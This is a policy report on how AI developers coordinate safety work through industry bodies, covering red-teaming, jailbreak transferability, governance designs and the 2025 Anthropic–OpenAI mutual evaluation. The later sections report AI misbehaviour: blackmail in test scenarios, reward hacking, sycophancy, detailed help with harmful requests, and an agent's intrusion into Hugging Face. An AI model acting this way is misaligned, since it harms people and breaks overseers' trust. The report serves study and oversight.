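# How AI developers can coordinate safety through an industry association: red-team testing, access thresholds, risk disclosure and abuse tracing

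## Why competing AI developers would coordinate on safety, and which bodies exist

An AI industry association is a body that AI developers set up and fund to coordinate their safety work. The main example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. Its members sell competing products, often to the same customers. To coordinate on safety, they have to share some of what they normally keep secret from each other, which includes how they train their models, how they defend them and who misuses them.

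### Frontier models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so the boundary moves as models improve. For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous capabilities. A company can therefore qualify even if a rival has recently released a stronger model. Lawmakers prefer to use the amount of computation in training. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), EU law flags models at 10^25 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps that go into training), while California and New York set the threshold at 10^26, so a model can fall under the European rule but not the American ones.

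A high-risk model is one whose tested capabilities could help cause severe harm, such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack. "Frontier" describes a model's rank among its contemporaries, so a model that could help build a weapon stops being a frontier model once newer models have overtaken it, but it remains high-risk.

Developers look for such capabilities by red-teaming, or attacking a model as an adversary would. They then add safeguards to stop or limit harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, checking users' identities, or running a classifier. Anthropic, for instance, describes the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model as AI systems that accompany the model and block dangerous cybersecurity uses.

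A jailbreak is an input or method that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Researchers call a jailbreak universal if it works consistently across many kinds of harmful request, rather than for a single question. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that one of its authors combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models.

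### Why rivals would cooperate

Developers have a reason to share findings about jailbreaks because a jailbreak for one model often works on another, a property researchers call transferability. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that a prompt generated against a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by AutoDAN, an automated jailbreaking program, also drew unsafe answers from OPT-125m, a model several hundred times smaller. An attacker can therefore develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), where no company is monitoring use, and then try it on a closed commercial model.

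How reliably attacks transfer is less clear. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, compared attack methods and found that the one that transferred best succeeded on other models about 43% of the time on average. That attack exploits language models' shared tendency to continue from an opening word such as "sure". *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) also suggests that models share only some weaknesses. It compared 150 models with one released model and found an average correlation of 0.64 in how vulnerable they were, with the lowest at 0.44, where 1 would mean an identical pattern of weak spots and 0 no relation.

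A jailbreak report from a rival doesn't prove that a developer's own model has the same weakness. It is therefore only a lead, but one worth checking, because rerunning a known attack takes far less work than discovering a new one. No developer seems safe enough to do without such leads. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that all of them performed worse under jailbreak attack than their ordinary safety ratings. This result shows a problem across the field, although the models may not share the same weaknesses.

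Users can also switch to another developer's model. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It concluded that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. If one company spends heavily on safeguards, attackers who have a choice will mostly switch to a model that is cheaper to jailbreak.

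That argument assumes that attackers move from one company to another, and the evidence for this is more indirect. Meserole (2026), who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that threat actors linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at every stage of a cyberattack, from reconnaissance to stealing data. He cited reports by Google and Anthropic. State-linked misuse is evidently a problem for more than one company, but this does not establish that users banned by one company then move to another.

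In one recorded case, the user who switched models was a defender. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* reports that Hugging Face said the guardrails on leading US models limited their usefulness against the intrusion. Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, ran it on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The switch was quick and nobody could have prevented it. An attacker whose request is refused can also switch to an open-weight model, and an agreement among the developers of closed models would not prevent that.

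The Hugging Face episode also illustrates the commercial reason to coordinate. A developer that blocks doubtful requests loses some legitimate customers to developers that answer them, and one that delays a release for more testing gives its rivals time to catch up. The developer alone bears these losses, while everyone, including its competitors, benefits from fewer attacks. If all developers delayed their releases for the same tests, none would fall behind.

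Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used roughly this logic in September 2026 when he called for the whole industry to slow down. In a discussion of that call on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast, Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make it hard to tell whether a company was keeping its word. The panel also asked whether Chinese developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot would slow down too. Any developer outside the agreement gains from the restraint of those inside it. The commercial case rests more on reasoning about incentives than on measurement. It is also the most awkward legally, because agreements between rivals to hold back their products draw close scrutiny under competition law.

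### The four tasks

An association's safety work falls into four tasks, and they build on one another.

In shared red-teaming, developers exchange attacks and test results, or test each other's models. When one company's testers find a jailbreak, the others can check whether it works on their own models before an outsider tries it.

Access thresholds set who may use a model, and after which checks, based on the model's measured capability. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which Meserole describes as programmes for trusted security practitioners, already do something similar within single companies. An association would try to agree on common thresholds.

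Risk disclosure means telling other developers, governments or the public about dangerous capabilities, weaknesses and accidents. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) treats information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as separate tools, and warns that a mechanism that mixes them may be too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight.

Abuse tracing links harmful use to an account, an actor or an AI agent. Each company sees only the traffic on its own service, so an operation that spreads its steps over several companies' models can look harmless to each company until they compare records.

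### Types of industry body

How far a body can take these tasks depends on what it can require of its members. Industries have developed four main forms.

| Type of body | What it can require | What it can do if a member refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Trade association | Fees, and any entry conditions that the members have agreed | End the membership |
| Standards body | Nothing by itself; companies choose whether to follow a standard, unless a law or a customer demands it | Withhold a certificate, if it issues them |
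| Information-sharing centre | Confidential handling of what members receive; contributing is usually voluntary | Cut off access to the shared information |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Compliance with binding rules, usually backed by inspections | Fine, suspend or expel |

MLCommons acts as a standards body when it publishes a benchmark. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced the Resilience Gap, a common measure of how much a system's safety drops when someone tries to jailbreak it. A developer that dislikes its score can ignore the benchmark, but a poor score may still put off customers who see it. A standard can also become binding later, when a regulator writes it into a rule or a large buyer writes it into a contract.

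In sectors such as banking and energy, companies already warn one another about cyberattacks through information-sharing centres. In the United States, many of these centres are called ISACs, short for "information sharing and analysis centers". They work because members expect to receive more information than they give. But a member can stay silent about something embarrassing, and the others may never find out.

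The standard example of a self-regulatory organisation is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are exploring a body on this model for AI. FINRA owes most of its power to a statute that obliges brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so a broker that FINRA expels loses its business. An AI developer could leave a voluntary association and stay in business.

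### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum has the legal form of a trade association. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues, although the Frontier Model Forum says that it does not lobby. It has three mandates:

- to identify best practices and support the development of standards for frontier AI safety and security
- to advance the science of the subject
- to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information about it

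Its main concern is severe risk to public safety, above all from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum's four founders in May 2024. The members were still Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI when Meserole testified in June 2026, and the Forum's *Publications* list, as of September 2026, shows no new members since then.

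The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company that wants to join to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The company must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and to society, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and support outside research. It must also have review processes that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. These conditions are substantive, but they concern whether a company has a process, so a member could meet all of them and still release a model that the other five thought dangerous.

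The Forum's output is mostly guidance. By September 2026 it had published eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects from biosafety thresholds to the security of AI agents. It also runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the founding companies and several philanthropic donors created in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists among the fund's results a 322-question test, developed by the biosecurity group SecureBio, of whether a model can give practical troubleshooting help in virus research. In 2025 the members also made a voluntary agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

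More recently the Forum has moved towards setting standards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, which scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four questions: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of cyberattack it enables, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft in the meantime. Developers do not currently share a definition of a "critical" jailbreak, and adopting the scale would give them one.

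The Forum has no publicly stated power to discipline a member. Its published accounts of its mission and membership criteria mention no fines, inspections or suspensions. Its structure would also make such powers hard to use. The operating board has one representative from each member company, most of them from policy or public affairs, so a decision to punish a member would fall to its competitors and the accused company itself. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders promised at launch to create an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds, but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the members' board. The Forum is also limited by its income, which was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, all of it dependent on the companies it would have to inspect. That pays for a small staff that convenes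 experts and writes reports.

The Forum also has no Chinese members, and it doesn't include SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models, or Nvidia. In July 2026 Nvidia launched a separate group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, to build and share open-source security tools. Raj lists 37 founding members, including SpaceX and Hugging Face, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are absent. Microsoft is the only company in both groups. The alliance's other 36 founding members don't receive a jailbreak report shared on the Forum's private channel unless somebody passes it on.

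## Setting up the association: members, money, board and the role of government

In 2026, lawyers, executives and policy researchers proposed AI bodies with far more power over their members than the Frontier Model Forum has. Most started from FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers, but disagreed about how much of it to copy, and most sharply about the role of government. Congress has passed no statute for AI like the one that empowers FINRA, so a body that developers set up today would lack most of FINRA's powers.

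### How FINRA works

FINRA governs more than 3,000 firms because membership is compulsory. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains that a company that issues shares can choose between stock exchanges, each with its own rules, but a broker has no alternative to FINRA. Industry fees give FINRA a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

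FINRA drafts its rules, subject to SEC review. A minor change takes effect when FINRA publishes it, but for the next 60 days the public can comment and the SEC can reverse it. A wholesale rewrite goes out for public comment first and needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also edit FINRA's rules itself, but rarely does.

FINRA's staff monitor and examine member firms and investigate suspected breaches. FINRA can fine a firm, order it to compensate customers, suspend it or bar it for good. A firm that disputes the penalty can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

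A voluntary association of AI developers could copy some of FINRA's model by contract, with members agreeing to examinations, an independent board and even fines. But it could not bind a developer that stayed outside, and its rules would not have the force of law. No government agency would correct a weak rule or act when the association failed to. The association would also lack the antitrust protection that lets rival brokers agree on standards through FINRA.

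### The designs on offer

In April 2026, Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, published a proposal for Congress to create a supervising agency and require frontier developers to join a self-regulatory organisation. The Frontier Model Forum would become that organisation. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), which followed in July, filled in the proposal's details and changed several of them.

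Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a framework for federal AI governance in June. According to Thomas, Google's framework adopted the FINRA structure under the name "FARO". OpenAI's framework relied more on government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it as a plan to write recent state laws into federal law, override the states, and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models.

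On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It argued that frontier AI was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, and that the United States needed a new approach to testing. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

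The FINRA-style body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are exploring, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would reportedly have no government supervisor.

### Who has to join

Compulsory membership prevents cautious developers from losing business to less cautious competitors. Thomas cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". But compulsory membership requires a statute, whereas developers can set up a voluntary body as soon as they agree on its terms.

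Hassabis's two stages also have a technical justification. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn that there is no settled science of frontier testing and that a one-time certificate fails for a system that keeps changing. A compulsory test written too early could therefore hold back safe models and pass dangerous ones. But the voluntary stage has no end date. Until it ends, developers' main reasons to take part are the chance to influence the later rules and, as Hassabis told Axios, the prestige of the "frontier" label.

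Foreign developers are hard to reach under any of the designs. Hassabis would test every frontier model wherever it was made, but TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he does not explain how a US body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu submit their models. Thomas would let US cloud hosts and resellers offer a closed foreign model only after the association had certified the version on sale. Foreign developers would have no vote, because their staff could not get the security clearances that biological and cyber tests require, and because Congress would never let a Chinese company help write US rules.

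Thomas concedes that a determined user could still get round this. He expects the rule to work better for businesses, which account for most of the volume. In the longer term, he favours an idea from Google's framework, under which each country would test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals.

### What counts as "frontier"

A membership rule needs a threshold that companies can tell whether they meet. For now, Thomas would use 10^26 floating-point operations of training computation, the figure that California and New York already use. Only a handful of models on the market exceed it. A developer can work out before training whether a model will cross this threshold, but it measures the scale of training rather than what the model can do, so a more efficient developer could build an equally dangerous model below it.

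Hassabis would use capability instead. Hindustan Times' *'Future is not yet written'* quotes his definition, under which a model is "Frontier-class" if it reaches certain scores on benchmarks that the standards body chooses and regularly updates. This test follows the risk more closely, but it also lets the body decide who its members are, and established developers could set the scores to suit themselves. Anthropic's white paper offers a combination of financial tests applied to the whole company as another option.

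Thomas expects capability to replace computation eventually as the measure for the threshold, but he would let the government supervisor control the threshold and limit the association to advice. The supervisor could also designate individual companies that had clearly organized themselves to stay below it. A voluntary association has nobody to hand this decision to, unless its members agree to accept an outside panel's ruling.

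### Who pays

Good testers are expensive. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns about $1 million a year. At that rate, the Frontier Model Forum's entire 2025 income would have paid for three. The Straits Times reports that Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need such people and the computing power for large-scale tests. Congress could fund it instead, but congressional appropriations are unstable and civil servants can't be paid $1 million.

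Credit ratings are the standard warning against industry money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. Nguyen and colleagues consider this the closest parallel to AI developers funding their own evaluators, and they propose splitting the budget by function. AI companies would not fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". They would pay for shared testing tools, which a body such as MLCommons could maintain. Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organisation RAND together with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights group, would carry out the evaluations. Each developer would commit money and model access in a single multi-year agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

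Thomas would instead collect the money through a levy on companies that sell computing power. The cost would pass through to all their customers, including those running foreign and open-weight deployments on US infrastructure, and no single developer could threaten to stop paying. The statute would set minimum and maximum rates.

Only Congress can impose such a levy. A voluntary association depends on subscriptions, so if three founders paid equal shares and one left, it would lose a third of its income. The split budget is more practical in the short run because it needs no new law, only a government or philanthropist willing to pay for the specifications.

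### Who sits on the board

In April, Thomas favoured giving every member company a board seat, alongside independent directors. By July, he preferred having the members jointly elect the industry governors, because a seat per company would make the board too large once the independents joined, and an elected governor is less able to push a rule that favours one company. He accepts that the founders may need individual seats for a transitional period.

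FINRA's board has twelve public governors and ten from the industry, and Thomas wants a similar margin. How the independents are chosen matters as much as their number. Under his procedure, a nominating committee with an independent majority proposes a candidate, who then needs a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. The supervisor can veto the result. Governors serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board can remove them. Since there are no sitting independents to approve the first group, the statute would name them or set up a selection committee.

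This is the most carefully worked-out safeguard against capture in any of the designs, but it also lets the industry governors block every independent candidate. Thomas wants independents whom the industry respects. The industry's harshest critics would probably not be appointed.

The designs also differ on who should serve on the board. Hassabis imagines winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Thomas thinks governors should be more like activist investors, because staff would write the rules and run the tests, while governors would approve the rules and judge disputes. Nguyen and colleagues worry about "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift while its official balance stays the same. They would reserve seats for allied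 governments and public-interest organisations.

### Whether the body tests models or accredits others

An association that tests models itself can run the same tests on all of them and compare the results. But it would need early access to every member's unreleased models, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that this would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Some of its findings could also be national security secrets. Hassabis proposes that the body write the test protocols and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security is at stake, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*.

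With accreditation, the association licenses outside auditors to do the testing, so it needs fewer engineers and holds fewer secrets than if it ran the tests itself. The auditors need common criteria. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes an effort to supply them, the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into specifications that third parties can check a model against.

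Thomas sees a practical flaw in accreditation. To check whether an auditor's results are valid, the association has to develop and run its own tests, duplicating the auditor's work. He proposes that it either audit members directly or regulate the process auditors follow, which is easier to verify. Nguyen and colleagues also favour certifying processes and continuous monitoring while the science is young. That seems the sensible place for a new association to start, as long as nobody presents a process certificate as evidence that a particular model is safe.

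### Whether a government supervises it

Under US constitutional law, a private body's rules cannot bind anyone unless the government approves them, so an association that wants authority over outsiders needs a government supervisor. The supervisor also keeps the association writing rules. Thomas argues that, without one, the association would serve its members best by writing one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stopping. He would let the supervisor set a deadline for a rule on a given subject and write the rule itself if the association's response fell short.

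The drawback of government involvement is political control. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating without any established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted. TechCentral reports critics' concern that Hassabis's plan would leave Washington with the same power to disable models. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) favours independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls.

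Thomas would rely for independence on the association's board, which the president could not dismiss. He would also restrict the supervisor's edits to listed subjects, require reasons for them and let a court review disputes. These limits matter because a supervisor that approves the budget can pressure board members it cannot dismiss.

Supporters of supervision disagree about which agency should do it. The SEC knows how to oversee a self-regulatory organisation but cannot evaluate a model for biological or cyber threats. In April, Thomas called for a new agency, and in July he proposed building one from the part of CAISI that tests models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei would give the authority directly to government, through an agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block unsafe models.

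### The June executive order and the plan that stalled

At the start of June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. It relies on developers voluntarily giving the government early access. According to ITPro, the government had been pressing developers to submit models a month before release, and Hassabis's proposed 30-day review closely resembles this. His plan would have an industry-funded body do the testing and would later require models to pass. An association could take over the testing, but the order gives it no authority over its members. The Fable 5 episode came within weeks of the order.

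A separate plan would have created a federally supervised body. In July Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a FINRA-style regulator that would answer to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises reporting by The Information. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it stalled because it had too little support inside the administration. The two accounts are compatible, and both depend on unnamed sources. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within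 the industry before it would go further.

Its main instrument since then has been a voluntary accord, which the heads of six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and said they would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Each company chooses its own auditor, so the accord leaves open who decides whether an auditor is competent.

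A statute looks difficult to pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, even though the November elections gave Democrats only 56 seats. But overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Thomas suggests that, in the meantime, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, and federal agencies could make compliance with CAISI-approved standards a condition of their contracts.

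### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) gave the body's tentative name and reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. By 4 December, none of the three had announced a launch, and no established news outlet had reported one. The body therefore has no confirmed members or powers.

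Under the reported plan, the Authority would support outside testing before release, write standards for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. 李 writes that some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up and wanted additional tests, but had not settled how CAISI and the Authority would divide the work.

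The organisers had discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR. They had not yet approached all of them. They did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many open-weight developers, although the standards could later apply to these developers if their models became capable enough.

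| Choice | Thomas, July 2026 | Hassabis, July 2026 | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for US frontier developers | Voluntary review, later a condition of US deployment | Undecided |
| Test for "frontier" | 10^26 operations now, capability later | Benchmarks that the body sets | Benchmarks that the Authority sets |
| Board | Small independent majority, elected industry governors | Independent majority of technical experts | Candidates for leading posts under discussion |
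| Testing | The association's own staff | The body, with federal agencies for national security | Certified auditors; direct testing undecided |
| Supervisor | A federal agency built from CAISI | Federal oversight | None |

Hassabis's and Google's public proposals both gave industry a role in setting standards, with federal oversight to check it. The body that the companies are reportedly building would keep that role without the oversight.

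### Capture, barriers to entry and the place of law

Thomas has several replies to the charge that developers would capture a body they pay for. He says that every form of regulation runs this risk, and that AI companies already influence policy through lobbying the public can't see. Developers also have a motive to see rules enforced against their rivals. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, so regulators and the public could watch each one more closely than anyone can watch 3,000 brokers.

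The rivalry argument is weaker when there are few members, because each company knows it will be examined in turn and may prefer a lenient examiner. FINRA's history also gives mixed support for self-regulation. The SEC required more diverse boards at self-regulators after the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, in which dealers kept their margins wide by avoiding certain price quotes. FINRA created a whistleblower office after Bernie Madoff's fraud. Thomas treats these reforms as lessons that a new body can adopt from the start. But both reforms came after the harm, and he argues for regulating AI because some of its harms would be irreversible.

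Smaller companies fear the rules will shut them out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposals for legislation. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks argued that audits and evaluations are fixed costs that large developers can absorb, and that they do not suit the many small custom models businesses use.

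Hassabis's plan exempts start-ups and academic systems whose models are not at the frontier. Thomas adds that anyone who trains a frontier model already spends billions of dollars on computing, so compliance costs would hardly deter them. This argument is convincing for companies that train such models, but much less so for a small company that adapts another developer's open-weight model. Under Thomas's plan, the US company that deploys a foreign open-weight model pays to test it and must attest that it has not weakened the safeguards. He would reduce this burden with a public registry of models that the supervisor had cleared at public expense. Companies that deploy open-weight models would still have no part in the association, which leaves Gomez's question of who writes the rules unanswered.

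The remaining objection is that self-regulation will replace law. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues from financial history that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The advocacy group ARI wants a regulator to set the standards, with industry practice as only one input. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, call for a new expert agency that would also cover competition and data protection. Thomas grants that Congress could in theory give an agency the same flexible hiring, industry funding and quick procedures, but replies that it never has, while it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organisations.

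In his reply, he defends a body backed by a statute and a supervisor. The Standards Authority would have neither, and its existence could make legislation seem less urgent. State law is the more immediate concern. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. Thomas expects a federal deal to combine binding rules for those who worry about safety with uniform national standards for those who want to override the states. If Congress overrode the state laws in return for a voluntary body, developers' promises to one another would replace their legal duties under those laws.

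## Sharing red-team tests between rival developers

An association can start shared red-teaming sooner than its other tasks, because two developers can arrange it by contract, without a statute or a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, but nobody has confirmed that they agreed to a second round. In June 2026, one company found a jailbreak in another's model, which led to a government order that took the model off the market for almost three weeks.

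### The procedure

Developers start a round of shared testing by agreeing on which models the testers will attack, which harms they will look for and which threat model they will use. A threat model describes the skill, resources and aims of the attacker the testers imitate. The same jailbreak can be a serious finding if that attacker is a state hacking unit, but a minor one if the attacker is an amateur who could not use the model's answer.

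The developer then gives testers access, usually through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests to a model. The developer can leave on the filters around the model, so that testers work under the same conditions as a real attacker, or turn them off to show how the model behaves when the filters fail. Testers learn most if they try both. They also need a sealed test environment, because several evaluation runs in 2026 reached real companies' systems. Finally, they need a record of the exact model version, settings and inputs so that the developer can reproduce each result.

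The testers grade each finding for severity and report it to the developer before anyone else, because anyone who learns of it before the fix could use it to attack a live product. When the developer has a fix, the testers repeat the attack with variations and check that the model still answers legitimate requests. The association then shares the finding with its other members, who try the attack on their own models.

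Telling other members about a jailbreak only after the fix is ready protects the developer whose model the testers attacked, but it may leave the others exposed, since jailbreaks often transfer between models. An association could send the others an early warning about the type of weakness and share the working attack later. Before a release, all these steps would have to fit into the testing window, which is 30 days in Hassabis's plan.

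### Four ways to divide the work

Rival developers can test each other's models directly. Their testers know how frontier models fail because they have seen their own fail. But testing also shows a competitor the model's capabilities and weak points, as Ehsan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*.

A shared outside tester avoids that problem and can run the same tests on every developer's models. The start-up Gray Swan does this with its Frontier Hazard Tracker, whose 17 indicators include reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a gap in the test without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, reward-hacking rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself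 and keeps editorial control, although it has developed twelve safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

An outside tester can also see more than a competitor could. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give four evaluators access to internal resources such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But developers can end voluntary access whenever they want. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute before release, which Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes as a first for a major model. Thezvi's newsletter *AI #190* reports that the institute had regained access by October.

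Members can run a shared test set on their own models and exchange only the scores, or they can pool the jailbreaks and weaknesses each has already discovered. The Frontier Model Forum runs such a pool. Its *Progress Update* says that members have shared vulnerabilities and whole repositories of jailbreaks, and that the Forum has used the arrangement to build test sets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The Forum plans to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership. It gives no figures for how many findings members have shared or how many led to a fix, so outsiders can't judge how well the pool works.

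| Arrangement | What a developer reveals | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals test each other | How its model fails, to a direct competitor | Contracts, staff time and tools adapted to an unfamiliar model | Testers may copy the model, go easy on it or exploit the result |
| Common outside tester | Possibly unreleased models and internal data, but not to a rival | Scarce experts, whom somebody must pay | The developer can restrict access or publication |
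| Shared test set | Its scores | Regular replacement of the questions | Developers can train models to pass |
| Pool of findings | Weaknesses that it has already found | Secure storage and legal rules | Members choose what to contribute |

A new association would do best to start with a shared pool of tests, which requires no access to anyone's model, and hire an outside tester when members need comparable results. Mutual testing takes more effort per finding, so it makes most sense as an occasional check on whether a company's own testers are missing something.

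### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2025

In the best-documented case of mutual testing, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in June and early July 2025 and published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which worked through a problem before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the same tests on its own models for comparison.

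All six models were already on sale, and the testers reached them through public APIs. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, so the results describe the models themselves. Products such as ChatGPT could have blocked some of the behaviour. The companies wanted to know what the models would attempt in deliberately difficult situations, not how often harm would occur in ordinary use.

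Anthropic did much of its testing with an automated auditor. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes the auditor as a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusal training, which played the user in invented scenarios. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. A second copy of Claude graded the conversations without being told which model it was grading.

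GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. When their instructions encouraged cooperation, they often gave detailed help with plainly harmful requests, including some about terrorism and illegal drugs. In most cases, a direct request was enough. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but usually needed a more elaborate pretext. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, and in some conversations models came to endorse apparent delusions.

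In separate scenarios where models had an opportunity to blackmail, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their rates are not comparable with those of the other models. It found no model "egregiously misaligned".

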